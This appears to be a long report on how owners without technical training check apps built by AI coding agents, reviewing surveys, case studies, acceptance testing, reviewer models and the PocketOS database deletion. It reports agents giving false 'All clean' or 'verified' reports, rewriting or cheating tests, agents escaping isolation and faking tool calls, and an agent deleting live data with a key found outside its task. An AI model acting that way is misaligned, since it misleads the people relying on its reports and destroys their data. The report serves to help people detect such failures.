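An owner who discovers a false report will naturally ask the agent why it happened. The agent might reply that it forgot to run the tests because it was concentrating on the calendar. The model generates this answer from the conversation, as it does any other reply. The conversation may show that no tests ran, so that part of the answer can be accurate, and the owner can have it checked. But the conversation contains no record of what inside the model led it to skip the tests, so the reason it gives is plausible but unsupported.

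The reasoning a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's written reasoning matched its later behaviour well. However, Smyth and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' reasoning left out what had driven their answers, and many owners never see the reasoning.

An apology doesn't prove that the agent's report was false either, because a model may also back down when the user is wrong. Yang's team started with 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or had corrected, and still checked the records for proof. For 56 of them, the team could not tell from the records what had gone wrong.

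Agents also explain software faults with too much confidence. In one of Yang's cases, a helper agent suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound. The main agent then reported as fact that the component carried no audio and was causing the silence, though nobody had tested it separately. An explanation like this can be a useful lead, but an owner who accepts it may pay to fix the wrong part.

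Evidence is stronger when the agent did not write it. A command log records which commands ran and what they returned, test output comes from the test program, and a screenshot shows what a page displayed. When the agent in Tang's logs blamed a hosting service for errors in the developer's own files, the developer ran the build again, and the output listed the same errors.

The agent can still influence this evidence by choosing what to run and what to show. One agent in Yang's study cut a code checker's output down to a single line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found an error. A screenshot may come from the test copy while customers use a different version, and a test result means little if the agent has rewritten the test.

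In rare cases, the log itself may be false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records from that episode showed clear signs of faked tool calls. Those agents expected someone to inspect their records, and nothing suggests that faked tool calls are common in app-building.

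Yang and colleagues propose that agents attach the evidence to each claim and state what they have not checked. For the hire firm, "double booking is fixed" would become "on the test copy, I booked the small mixer twice for 3 May and the app refused the second booking; I have not tried hires that overlap by one day". The researchers have not tested whether such reports help people make better decisions, and the agent could get this report wrong too. But the owner could repeat the booking in a minute, and would know to try the overlapping dates next.

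## How owners without technical training check results

Most people who build software with AI check it mainly by using it, whether or not they have technical training. An owner might, for example, book the small mixer twice to see whether the app rejects the second booking. When something looks wrong, they usually prompt the agent again. Some also ask the agent to look for its own mistakes, get staff to try to break the app, or compare the work of two tools. Others use the result without checking it.

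Researchers have hardly studied these habits in small firms. The evidence comes from students, product teams, an online survey and a few people who wrote about their own apps.

### Running the app and looking at it

In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students build a web app with Replit. Nine came from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. Both groups mostly tested the app or asked Replit to fix it, and they rarely opened the code, probably in part because Replit hides it by default. The groups differed more in how they described what they wanted, with the advanced students much more likely to mention the feature concerned and the relevant part of the code. An owner without technical training can name the feature but usually can't identify the code behind it.

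Product team members in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) similarly tested prototypes by using them. They checked whether each one behaved correctly in different situations as well as whether it looked plausible. One participant admitted to sometimes getting lazy and just typing "error" so that Cursor would do the debugging.

*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) measured how long this takes. Participants built a web app with Bolt.diy, an open-source app builder, and refined it until they were satisfied. Sessions lasted 15.2 minutes on average, of which participants spent 4.7 minutes typing instructions, in three rounds. After each round they had to come back, try the app, work out what was wrong and put it into words. One participant called this the most frustrating part. The participants were developers building small test projects, and an app that satisfied them could still have faults.

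An owner who uses the app, rather than only reading the agent's closing message, can see what the software does. The owner also knows the business better than a hired developer would, and may notice immediately that a weekend price is wrong. But the owner may conclude too much from a few tries. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people without technical training did this when judging how an AI tool would handle a particular kind of input.

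### What 162 users said about checking

The best comparison of people with and without training is a survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), *From Prompting to Verification*. They recruited vibe coders through Prolific, a website where people take part in research, and kept 162 complete responses, 54 each from non-developers, novices who had done a course or small projects, and people who worked with code professionally or academically.

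Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median for each group.

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or reviews the code carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Usually runs the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Runs the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
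| Trusts code without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Reprompts after an error instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes gives up because the code is too hard to understand | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the differences in the last two rows are unlikely to be due to chance, and both are modest. Group membership accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers about reprompting and 7% in answers about giving up.

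In the first two rows, the typical respondent claimed both to test the code carefully and to run it once, but a single run is not much of a careful test. Some non-developers may regard a successful run as a careful test, while a professional may mean that they also read the code. The survey data are not enough to confirm this, because nobody watched the respondents work.

People also reported how often they check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said "always", while the most common answer among novices was "often". Non-developers chose less frequent answers more than the other groups did, and they were the only group in which anyone said "never".

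The groups had similar opinions of the code itself. They agreed that it was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it sometimes looked correct but behaved incorrectly. Fawzy and colleagues suggest that there may be a "perception–action gap", in which people of all backgrounds know that the code can be faulty but those with less experience are less able to do anything about it. They present this as a hypothesis to test in studies of actual behaviour. The questions were also very general, so a respondent could agree that AI code is fragile because they had heard others say so, without knowing what a missing permission check is.

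The researchers then tested whether practice could explain the differences between the groups, accounting for how many hours a week people spent vibe coding, how long they had been doing it, and how much they coded without it. Group membership then no longer predicted reprompting, giving up or how often people checked. The difference in reprompting almost disappeared. The estimates still suggested that professionals gave up less often, but the sample was too small to be sure, and none of the measures of practice clearly predicted giving up either.

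People who coded without AI tended to check results more often, but 46% of the non-developers never did any coding without AI. People who had been vibe coding for longer reprompted less, but they did not clearly check more often. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that practice causes better habits. Still, it gives owners little reason to expect that another year with the same agent will be enough to make them check more often.

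The 54 non-developers may also not resemble owners. Only 15 of them (27.8%) used vibe coding for work, and nine made software for production use at work, while 65% used it for hobbies. Most used ChatGPT and only one used Cursor, so many of them may have been copying code out of a chatbot instead of supervising an agent. An owner with paying customers has more to lose than a hobbyist when an app fails, and so has more reason to check it, but may have less time to do so.

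The grouping was also imprecise. A quarter of the 96 people whose answers could be matched with an earlier screening question put themselves in a different group about four weeks later. Almost all of them moved into or out of the middle group, and only one switched between non-developer and professional.

### Accounts of skipped checks

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review by the same team, is bleaker. It covers 132 accounts from blogs, forums and news articles of people checking code or not checking it. People skipped checking in 36% of these accounts, tested or edited the code by hand in 29%, simply trusted it in 18%, and left the checking to the AI in 10%.

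These are shares of accounts, and one article could supply several. Some accounts came from journalists or other commentators describing what they thought users did. The categories also overlap, because the reviewers' definition of skipped checking includes relying only on whether the code runs. That is probably why 2% of the accounts fall into the separate category for running the code to see if it works.

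More importantly, the way the team chose its sources inflates the share of skipped checks. They wanted examples of vibe coding, so they left out experienced developers who supervised the AI closely and skipped no checks. The remaining writers had chosen to post about their experience online, where an app built in an afternoon without testing makes a more interesting story than a week of careful checks. Survey respondents, in contrast, may have described themselves as more careful than they are. Neither source gives a rate that applies to small-firm owners.

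### When reprompting stops working

Reprompting is often reasonable. Fawzy and colleagues note in their survey that it may be efficient, and many errors go away when the user reports them. It becomes a problem when the agent keeps failing and the user has nothing new to tell it.

In *An experiment in vibe coding* (December 2025), Nolan Lawson, an experienced web developer, wanted his wife to have an app for her travel itineraries. He first let her try to build it herself with Bolt, an app-building website. She had some experience with web pages and WordPress, but the AI made errors and then got stuck in a loop that she could not break.

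Lawson could look at similar mistakes and tell roughly where they came from. Sometimes the fault was in the backend, the server side of the app. Other times the AI needed to write a test for a particular piece of code, or needed a screenshot to work out why the page looked wrong. He took over, moved the project to Claude Code and finished the app in about five hours without editing any code himself.

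He also switched from Bolt to Claude Code, so this isn't a clean comparison of two people. He had found Bolt fine for a first version but slow and unreliable at fixing things afterwards, so his wife might have got further with Claude Code. Still, his examples show that technical vocabulary helps narrow down where the agent has to look.

An owner can do a little of this without knowing the technical terms, for example by taking a screenshot. The owner of the hire firm may not know what a backend is, but can notice that a weekend price is right in the calendar and wrong on the invoice. By reporting this, the owner lets the agent know that at least one screen has the correct price. The owner can also check the same price again after the fix.

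### A teacher tests a school-trips app

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) is a much longer account. Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, wanted an app to manage pupils, classes, trips and payments. She wrote most of the specification in Romanian, and her co-author Christian Mancas, a database expert, added four technical requirements. Google AI Studio, a browser-based tool for building apps, produced the first version in about seven minutes, and the two of them spent more than 24 hours testing it.

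The app looked impressive. Its Romanian was excellent, and its sample data was plausible, with real towns and tourist attractions. Many of the rules worked. The app blocked duplicate entries for the same pupil, and when a user added pupils to a class, it listed only those who were old enough and not already enrolled elsewhere that year.

Other rules worked only some of the time. Pupils had to be born after 2013 and at least six years old when they enrolled. The pop-up calendar blocked birth dates that were too early, but users could type in any date, even one in the future. A tester who always used the calendar might have concluded that the rule was in place. The hire firm could have the same problem if its app refused a double booking made through the calendar but accepted one that an employee typed in.

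The testers also found that the headings in a financial summary had slipped by one column, so the figures stood under the wrong labels. A list meant to show pupils who had not paid showed everyone who had signed up for a trip. The app also let the testers move a trip to the year 1, because nobody had written a rule against it when one had seemed unnecessary.

The teacher tested how the app behaved, and her co-author tested the database and the backup file. A second paper, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), describes how they got the app ready to share with her colleagues. They tested every item in the specification and everything the tool had added without being asked. They sent back a list of faults and requests, then tested those items again in the new version. Once all of them passed, they tested the whole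 app again from the beginning.

The four rounds of testing took more than 24, 8, 4 and 20 hours. The last round, the complete retest, found no new faults. The teacher did about 80% of the work, or roughly 45 of the 56 hours.

The paper overstates the procedure's merits by calling it "sound, complete, and optimal". Its argument that the procedure always ends relies partly on users being able to accept the remaining faults or give up. A clean final round shows only that two people found no more faults. The routine is still sensible, and a non-programmer carried out most of it, but an owner might not have a database expert available for the rest.

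### Asking the same agent to find its mistakes

In the survey, the typical respondent in every group asked the AI to find or fix its own mistakes. This covers both asking the agent to repair a fault the user has found and asking it to find faults nobody has noticed yet.

Google's tool corrected most of the faults on the first list at the first attempt, including the slipped headings, but its reports of success were much less reliable than its repairs. After the first list, it reported that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled", but the app still accepted impossible birth dates typed by hand, and Microsoft Access could not open the new backup file. After the second list, it again reported that everything was complete and verified, though users still could not select and copy part of a report.

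According to the two papers, the tool runs its own automatic tests. The teacher and her co-author found the remaining faults by going back to each feature and trying it, whatever the tool had said. If they had instead asked it whether the date rule now worked, it would probably have said yes again.

When an agent checks its own work, it can repeat the misreading that caused the fault, just as it can when it writes its own tests. One writer quoted in Fawzy and colleagues' review warned that people who use the same model to write and correct code get a false sense of security. A self-check can still be worth a minute if the agent names a case the owner can try, but the owner learns very little if the agent says it found no problems.

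### Staff who try to break the app, and a second tool

Christopher Lee did a more organised review of the roofing company's customer database that IT Brew described. He co-founded a marketing and technology firm that helped the roofer build the database, and he has more technical experience than most owners of roofing companies. The article doesn't describe what the roofer checked personally.

After every change, Lee checks the screens for missing buttons or text that won't scroll, and skims the database for data in an unexpected form. Then he asks whether the business process works, meaning whether users can do what the app is for.

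An owner could do the first and the last of these without any training. At the hire firm, the owner might book a digger, change the dates, take a payment, refund it, and then see whether the calendar and the invoice still agree. The database is harder to check, though an owner who can export the bookings to a spreadsheet may notice an empty return date or a price in the wrong column. Seeing whether an ordinary employee could change those records would take more knowledge.

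Lee also asks the people who use the app to try to "break" it. They may find a button that doesn't work on a phone, or a new type of data that causes a wrong calculation. He then sends the AI a copy of the error or an annotated screenshot, or adds a rule about what a field may contain.

Staff are useful testers because some of them use the app differently from the owner. The person at the counter, for example, knows that a builder might return a mixer two days early and want to swap it for a ladder. Asking staff to break the app also gives them a different aim from asking whether they like it. The article shows that this approach is practical, but not how well it works, because it doesn't report how many faults the approach caught or missed.

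During development, Lee compares the output of Codex and Claude Code. A non-expert owner could do something similar by giving two tools the same page of rules and entering the same bookings in the apps they build. If one app charges £40 for a weekend and the other £120, at least one is wrong or the rule is unclear. Matching prices are weaker evidence that the apps are right, because both tools may have misread the same vague sentence in the same way.

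Even a clear difference between an app and a benchmark does not show where the fault is. Christian Mancas built his own version of the school-trips app as a benchmark, and two of its database tables, for towns and counties, seemed to be missing from the AI's version. He later found them in the backup file, so the fault was in the app's list of what the database contained.

Two apps whose finished screens look equally good to an owner can also differ greatly in the quality of their code. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) used SonarQube, a program that scans code for structural problems and estimates how long they would take to fix. The estimate was 3,771 minutes for Lovable's projects, 1,688 for Replit's and 941 for those of the best tool in the comparison. It would be rash to choose a tool from these figures, because one unusual project raised Lovable's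 and the free versions of these products may differ from the premium ones. The scan also measures how hard the code will be to maintain, which is little evidence of whether the app follows the owner's rules.

### How many tries it takes

Simple arithmetic shows how easily a fault can escape someone who tests by using the app. Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of all uses, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it never appears in *n* tries is

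(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the hire firm's app miscalculates 2% of bookings, an owner who makes 20 test bookings has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no errors. The owner needs 149 test bookings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For rare faults, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the fault rate.

| Share of uses with the fault | Chance that 20 tries miss it | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
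|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |

This assumes that the owner recognises the error whenever it appears. A double booking is hard to overlook, but an owner could easily miss a few pounds of missing tax. If the owner spots a fault that appears in 2% of tries only half the time, they have an 82% chance of missing it in 20 tries and need 299 tries for a 95% chance of catching it.

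In practice, an owner's tests are also seldom independent. Someone in a hurry may book the same mixer for the same three weekdays each time. If the price is wrong only when a hire runs from one month into the next, neither 20 nor 200 such bookings will reveal the error.

When a fault occurs every time under a particular condition, the owner can find it with a single test. If a hire app fails whenever a hire crosses the end of a month, one booking from 30 April to 2 May will reveal the fault. In the school-trips app, typing one birth date instead of picking it from the calendar exposed the fault. Which cases the owner tries therefore matters more than how many, although the owner has to think of the right case first.

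Customers will eventually run into the faults that the owner's tests missed. If a fault affects 2% of bookings, the hire firm, with 300 bookings a month, can expect about six wrong ones in the first month. A customer will probably complain, though perhaps only after several others have paid the wrong price.

The count also restarts when the agent changes the app, because a fix in one place can break something elsewhere. For this reason, Lee repeats his review after every change, and the teacher and her co-author spent 20 hours on features that had already passed.

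### Faults that never reach the screen

Repeating a test does not help if the fault has no visible effect for the tester. For example, an app may hide the refund button from employees while its server still accepts refund commands from them. An owner who logs in as an employee would not see the button, no matter how many times they tried, and so would not discover the fault.

Stored data can hide faults of this kind too. When Christian Mancas exported the school-trips database as a script, he found that the links between its tables carried an instruction to delete everything that depended on a deleted record. One click could delete a county along with hundreds of rows in seven other tables, including its towns, their schools and tourist attractions, the classes, the trips and the records of who had taken part.

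Nobody had asked for the deletion instructions in the exported script. The tool mentioned them only as a bracketed database term in its description of the export file, where a non-programmer would almost certainly miss it. Christian Mancas also tried the script in a second database program, which rejected one of the instructions because it could set off a circular chain of deletions. He had the tool remove all such instructions from the script. Since he found them in an exported file, the running app may not have deleted records in quite the same way.

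The hire firm would face a similar risk if deleting a worn-out digger from the list also deleted its past bookings and invoices. The digger would disappear from the screen, as the owner intended, and the owner might not notice the missing invoices until preparing the tax return months later. The owner could find the fault in a minute by deleting an item from a test copy and looking for its old bookings, but only an owner who already suspected the fault would think to try this.

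Owners can miss faults that only affect other people. Lawson noticed that parts of the travel app the AI had built could be difficult for people who cannot see the screen or use a mouse. His wife could do both, so the app worked well for her and she would have had no reason to complain. A hire firm's customers are more varied than its owner and staff, and one who can't use the booking page may ring a competitor without reporting the problem.

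Owners cannot detect these faults by checking that the app is running normally either. IT Brew also spoke to Mike Toole, who runs security and IT at a cybersecurity company and built an app that helps colleagues meet for coffee. He monitors whether people still use the app and which codes the server returns, where 200 means that a request succeeded. These checks are easy ways to notice that something has stopped working. But a server can return 200 after booking one digger to two builders, and staff will keep using the app because they won't know about the error until both builders arrive.

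## Checks and limits that do not require reading code

The hire firm's owner could catch the double booking before two builders arrive for one digger by entering both bookings on a test copy of the app and checking whether it refuses the second. A check like this, stated in terms of the business, is called an acceptance test, and the owner only has to know what the app should do.

Acceptance tests work for constraints on the result, such as the rules on tax and double booking. They cannot show whether the agent changed live customer records along the way. For that, the owner needs software that enforces the rules while the agent works, or limits on what the agent can access. A second model or a paid expert can also review the code. Of the 151 sources on safeguards that Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed, 109 report testing and 108 report human review, but these counts do not show whether either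 works.

### Acceptance tests with known answers

The owner should work out each answer before looking at the app, because a plausible price on the screen is easy to accept. Suppose the small mixer costs £40 a day including tax, and a weekend counts as one day.

| What the owner enters | What the app should do |
|---|---|
| Small mixer, Friday evening to Monday morning | Charge £40 in the calendar, on the invoice and on the receipt |
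| The same mixer, Saturday to Tuesday, with the dates typed in | Refuse the booking |
| A ladder, 30 April to 2 May | Charge the amount the owner worked out by hand |
| A refund, from an ordinary employee's login | Refuse the refund |
| A hire that starts on the afternoon another one ends | Nobody has decided yet |

The last row cannot serve as a test until the owner decides whether the firm needs time to clean the mixer between hires. The row is still worth writing down because the agent would otherwise guess the answer.

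The firm's old spreadsheet contains many more known answers. The owner can have the agent import last month's 300 bookings into the test copy, then check that the app's prices match the invoices line by line. Matching totals are not enough, since an overcharge can cancel out an undercharge. If a fault affects 2% of bookings, there is only a 0.2% chance that it will affect none of 300 random bookings. The check works only if the import uses the same price calculator as the booking screen. The owner also has to correct any invoices that predate the weekend rule, or the test will check for the wrong price.

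Few people check against known answers, even among scientists who write code for research. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 accounts of how such scientists checked AI-written code. In 52.8%, the scientist ran the code to see whether it produced errors, in 7.5% they compared its output with an earlier result, and in 2.8% they used a set of tests. A scientist may have no earlier result to compare with because the calculation is new, whereas a firm with a year of invoices can check the code's output against them.

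An owner might ask the agent to write the tests too. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) warns that an agent can trivially pass tests it wrote itself, and recommends comparing results with facts that the code's author cannot fake. But agents are competent at writing tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared Claude's tests with two collections of human-written ones, partly by planting small errors in the code and checking whether the tests detected them. The results were broadly comparable on all four measures. Even so, a competently written test can repeat the agent's misreading of a rule, so the owner should supply the expected results and let the agent turn them into tests.

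It also helps to keep some test cases from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents in ImpossibleBench, cheating fell almost to zero. The owner can give the agent the rule and two examples, then test the result with a different item and different dates.

Repeating the list after every change is tedious, but another AI tool could do some of it. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) uses an agent that operates a web browser to test whole apps built from plain-language specifications. An owner could have a similar agent work through the list and save a screenshot of each result. The owner would still need to repeat a few tests by hand, because the agent's report is also an AI's account of its own work.

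Testing a program with random input can reveal crashes without anyone working out the correct answers first. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used this method to compare AI-written versions of standard utility programs with the latest human-written ones. The AI-written versions were typically as reliable and often more so, though programmers had directed the agents. This is reassuring about crashes, but an app that passes these tests can still produce wrong results, such as charging for three days instead of two for a weekend.

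### Telling the agent exactly what failed

A failed acceptance test also gives the agent something precise to repair. *Vibe-Coding: Feedback-Based Automated Verification with no Human Code Inspection* (Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters. The intended users are people such as city planners and game designers, who know what a system should do but cannot inspect its code. A model writes the code, a program runs it and checks its behaviour, and the model gets a report of what went wrong, all without anyone reading the code.

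The researchers invented a game so that the model could not have learned its rules in training. Farmers and warriors live in a village near a dragon's cave. They can grow wheat, use it to add villagers, walk to the cave and attack. The model had to write code that gives every villager a job at each step so that they kill the dragon within 30 steps.

The checks use a notation for saying how often something must happen. The expression

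◇ⁿₜ φ

is true at a given step if the condition φ holds in at least *n* of the *t* steps starting there. "Someone attacks the dragon at least once in the first 15 steps" becomes ◇¹₁₅ (number of attackers ≥ 1), evaluated at the start of the game. Setting *n* equal to *t* means that the condition must hold at every step in that period. The rule against double booking has this form, because no item may have more than one booking on any date.

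Töpfer and colleagues compared three kinds of report. The vaguest gave only the outcome, such as a loss with the dragon at 50 health points. The second covered crashes and invalid job assignments. The most detailed added the rules of play that the code had broken, for example that nobody had attacked in steps 1 to 15. They made ten attempts with each kind, using GPT-5 nano, a small model that is no longer current, and ended an attempt after ten unsuccessful rounds. With the most detailed reports, the model usually produced working code within a few rounds. With only the outcome, it often got stuck. Sometimes it alternated between adding so many villagers that the wheat ran short and sending everyone to attack, which left nobody to farm.

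Part of the gain from the detailed reports may come from hints about strategy, since rules such as "attack early" also tell the model how to win. This matters little in practice, because an owner's reports would give similar hints. A more important limit is that no city planner or game designer took part. The researchers, who know formal logic, wrote the rules themselves, and they describe the result as evidence of feasibility. The method can find only the faults that its rules describe and its test runs trigger.

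StaminaBench's results also support this. The owner's list of tests already contains most of what a detailed report needs. Each row gives the booking and the expected answer, so the owner only has to add what the app did instead.

### Software that makes the agent show its evidence

Acceptance tests reveal little about whether an agent followed constraints on the process. A separate program can check some of these constraints before the agent moves to its next step. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such program, built for developers who keep standing rules in a file.

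After the agent drafts a plan, ZORO sends the plan and the rules to another model, which places each rule next to the steps it affects. At the hire firm, "ask before adding a paid service" would appear under "send text reminders". The user then decides whether each rule is only a reminder, requires evidence, or requires evidence and a test. If the agent tries to complete a step without the required evidence, ZORO blocks it and lists the rules the agent has yet to address. Afterwards, the user can comment on how the agent applied a rule, and a model suggests better wording for that rule.

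The researchers tested this on nine tasks in two projects of their own. They ran each task once in each of four conditions, using the agent Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two software engineers then checked the code and the chat history.

| Condition | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a file | 51% | 64% |
| Rules in a file, and the agent marks steps complete | 55% | 65% |
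| Rules placed in the plan | 68% | 61% |
| Rules placed in the plan, with evidence required | 80% | 77% |

With the full system, agents followed rules more often than in any other condition, by more than chance would explain. The differences in completed features could be due to chance. Compliance with process rules, such as asking before a destructive action, rose the most, from 35% to 87%. Compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn coding conventions from the existing code, but can't learn from it that it should ask first.

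Even at 80% compliance, an owner with five rules should expect an average of one breach per job, whether or not breaches tend to occur together. The researchers found that many of the remaining failures came from loopholes in the rules. One user had forbidden the app to expose personal information, and the agent left out the customer ID altogether. An agent told to ask before adding a paid service might similarly sign up for a free trial that starts charging in a month.

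The evidence also comes from the agent. ZORO can reject a step that has no evidence, but Ma and colleagues warn that the evidence does not guarantee that the agent followed the rule, and that trusting it too much risks false confidence. The developers in their user study could judge code offered as evidence, but a non-expert owner would have to rely on the plain-language summary beside it.

All 12 people in that study were experienced programmers, and some stopped requiring evidence for a rule once they had seen the agent follow it. They enforced 77 rules in the first task and 56 of those again in the second. An agent that breaks a rule 20% of the time will still pass most single checks, so one pass is a weak reason to stop checking.

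ZORO used about four times as many tokens as ordinary vibe coding and needs manual installation, which probably rules it out for most owners on app-building websites. They can still ask for a plan with the relevant rules written under each step. In the experiment, putting rules in the plan helped even without evidence, although ZORO placed them.

Ma and colleagues also suggest enforcing some rules with ordinary programs that don't use an AI model. A program that rejects every price without tax applies the rule the same way throughout a long session. However, someone has to build it correctly, and it can enforce only what a program can recognise.

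### A second model as reviewer

An owner who cannot read code can use a second model to check it. The owner can give the model the page of rules and the project files, then ask it to list each suspected breach and a way to reproduce it. This check might find, for example, a refund command that any employee could send.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of how much a reviewer helps. The reviewer, called a critic, read the record of the agent's work after every five or ten steps. It looked for errors such as repeating a failed command and gave the agent brief general advice, with no code or commands to copy. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, the much weaker Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of 500 repair tasks, compared with 8.8% on its own. It still failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks, and the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28.

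The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026. In February, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests would lower the scores both with and without a reviewer, so they do not explain the difference. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. This is more troubling here because Opus might have steered the weaker agent towards a solution it already knew.

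The result is also hard to apply to a small firm because the reviewer was much stronger than the builder. An owner with access to the stronger model would normally use it to build the app. The study does not show how much a second model adds when the builder is as strong as the reviewer.

A poor reviewer can make an agent perform worse. Qwen3-4B, a very small model without special training, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 20.4% to 16.8%, although it raised the score of another agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 21.6% to 29.8%. After training on reviews by Opus and on comparisons between better and worse reviews, Qwen3-4B raised GPT-OSS-120B's score to 34.8%. A slightly larger untrained reviewer complained almost exclusively that the agent had not verified its work, which distracted some agents from repairs they would otherwise have finished. An owner who pastes every review comment into the chat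 could therefore make the app worse. It is safer to pass on only the comments describing problems that the owner or someone else can reproduce.

The reviewer can also end up writing the code. When Gandhi and colleagues let Opus suggest specific code, Qwen3-32B's score rose to 40.6%. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks, the agent had copied more than 30% of the lines in its final code from the reviewer. This is a good way to repair software, but the reviewer is then no longer an independent check on the repair, though the acceptance tests still are.

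Two models may also overlook the same faults. Suppose each has a 10% chance of misreading "a weekend counts as one day". If the misreadings are independent, both models get the rule wrong 1% of the time. If the vague wording misleads them in the same way, both could get it wrong up to 10% of the time, and at that limit the reviewer would catch none of the misreadings.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024), ChatGPT wrote code and then judged whether that code was correct. Its verdicts were often inaccurate and sometimes contradicted each other, and asking it for a test report did not substantially improve its detection of wrong code. That experiment involved one model, now very old, reviewing its own work. Gandhi and colleagues used different models but did not measure which faults both overlooked. Having a model from another company review the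 code, in a fresh session without the builder's explanations, is a reasonable precaution, but neither study measured its benefit.

An owner can test the reviewer if the firm still has a version of the app with a fault that it later fixed. The owner can request a review of that version without mentioning the fault. A reviewer that misses the fault deserves less trust on the current version, though finding one old fault proves little.

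### Paying an expert to look

A paid expert can read the code, send commands that the app's screens do not offer and inspect the accounts behind the app. The expert who helped the Bucharest teacher found the dangerous deletion instructions by examining an exported database, which the teacher had no reason to do.

The usual figures for human review predate AI coding. In 2008 research cited by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, Capers Jones estimated that formal inspection finds 60–65% of hidden defects, while most forms of testing find about 30%. Using both would leave about a quarter of the defects, if the two methods were independent. Formal inspections are slow and systematic, so a freelancer who spends an afternoon with an unfamiliar app probably finds fewer defects.

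An expert may also use scanning software, and the choice of scanner can change the result. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) ran several kinds of checker on programs written in C++. One of them, ESBMC, analyses the possible paths through a program, while others, called sanitizers, watch for errors as a program runs. ESBMC flagged 1,160 programs that the sanitizers did not, and the sanitizers flagged 537 that ESBMC did not. AI-written code came out worse than human code in the sanitizers' results but better in ESBMC's. These programs are very different from an app made with Replit or Lovable, so the rates do not apply to such apps. But an owner who hears that "the security scan was clean" should ask what the scan looks for.

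The expert does not know how the hire firm works and could easily approve an app that charges three days for a weekend. The owner can make better use of the time by handing over the five rules, the results of the acceptance tests and some specific questions:

- Can an employee who is not the manager issue a refund without using the button?
- Can a customer see someone else's booking by changing the web address?
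- Which passwords and keys can the agent find, and what is the worst thing it could do with each?
- What happens to old invoices when somebody deletes an item?
- Can you restore last night's backup on a test copy while I watch?

The answers apply only to the version the expert examined. If the agent rebuilds the refund screen the following week, the first question has to be asked again. The owner therefore needs to know which changes require another review. The obvious ones are changes to logins, payments, refunds and deletion.

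### The deletion at PocketOS

All these checks cover work the agent has done or is about to do. They would help little if the agent could destroy the firm's records in one step, as happened at PocketOS in April 2026. The company makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

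Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. A trade-press report copied into the AI Incident Database gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th. On Crane's account, the events went like this:

1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software. It ran into a login credential that did not match.
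2. Instead of asking for help, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched the files for a key that would let it do so and found one that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system carried out the request without asking anyone to confirm it.
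5. The volume held the live database. The backups that PocketOS relied on were on the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest usable copy was three months old.

Landymore reports in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that the deletion took nine seconds. Some car-rental firms then could not find records for customers collecting cars. PocketOS went back to the old copy and began reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

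Accounts of the recovery differ, partly because they were written at different times. The trade-press report states that after more than 30 hours Railway could not say whether recovery was possible, and it gives an estimate of weeks for the reconstruction. In a post dated 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Landymore writes that Railway restored all of it. Neither article cites an independent check that nothing was missing. Railway also told its customers that it keeps off-site backups for disasters, so the claim that every backup was gone seems to have been true only of the backups PocketOS could reach itself.

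Railway has confirmed much of the sequence. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the agent found a long-lived key on disk and used it to request the deletion. Requests sent this way took effect immediately, while a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

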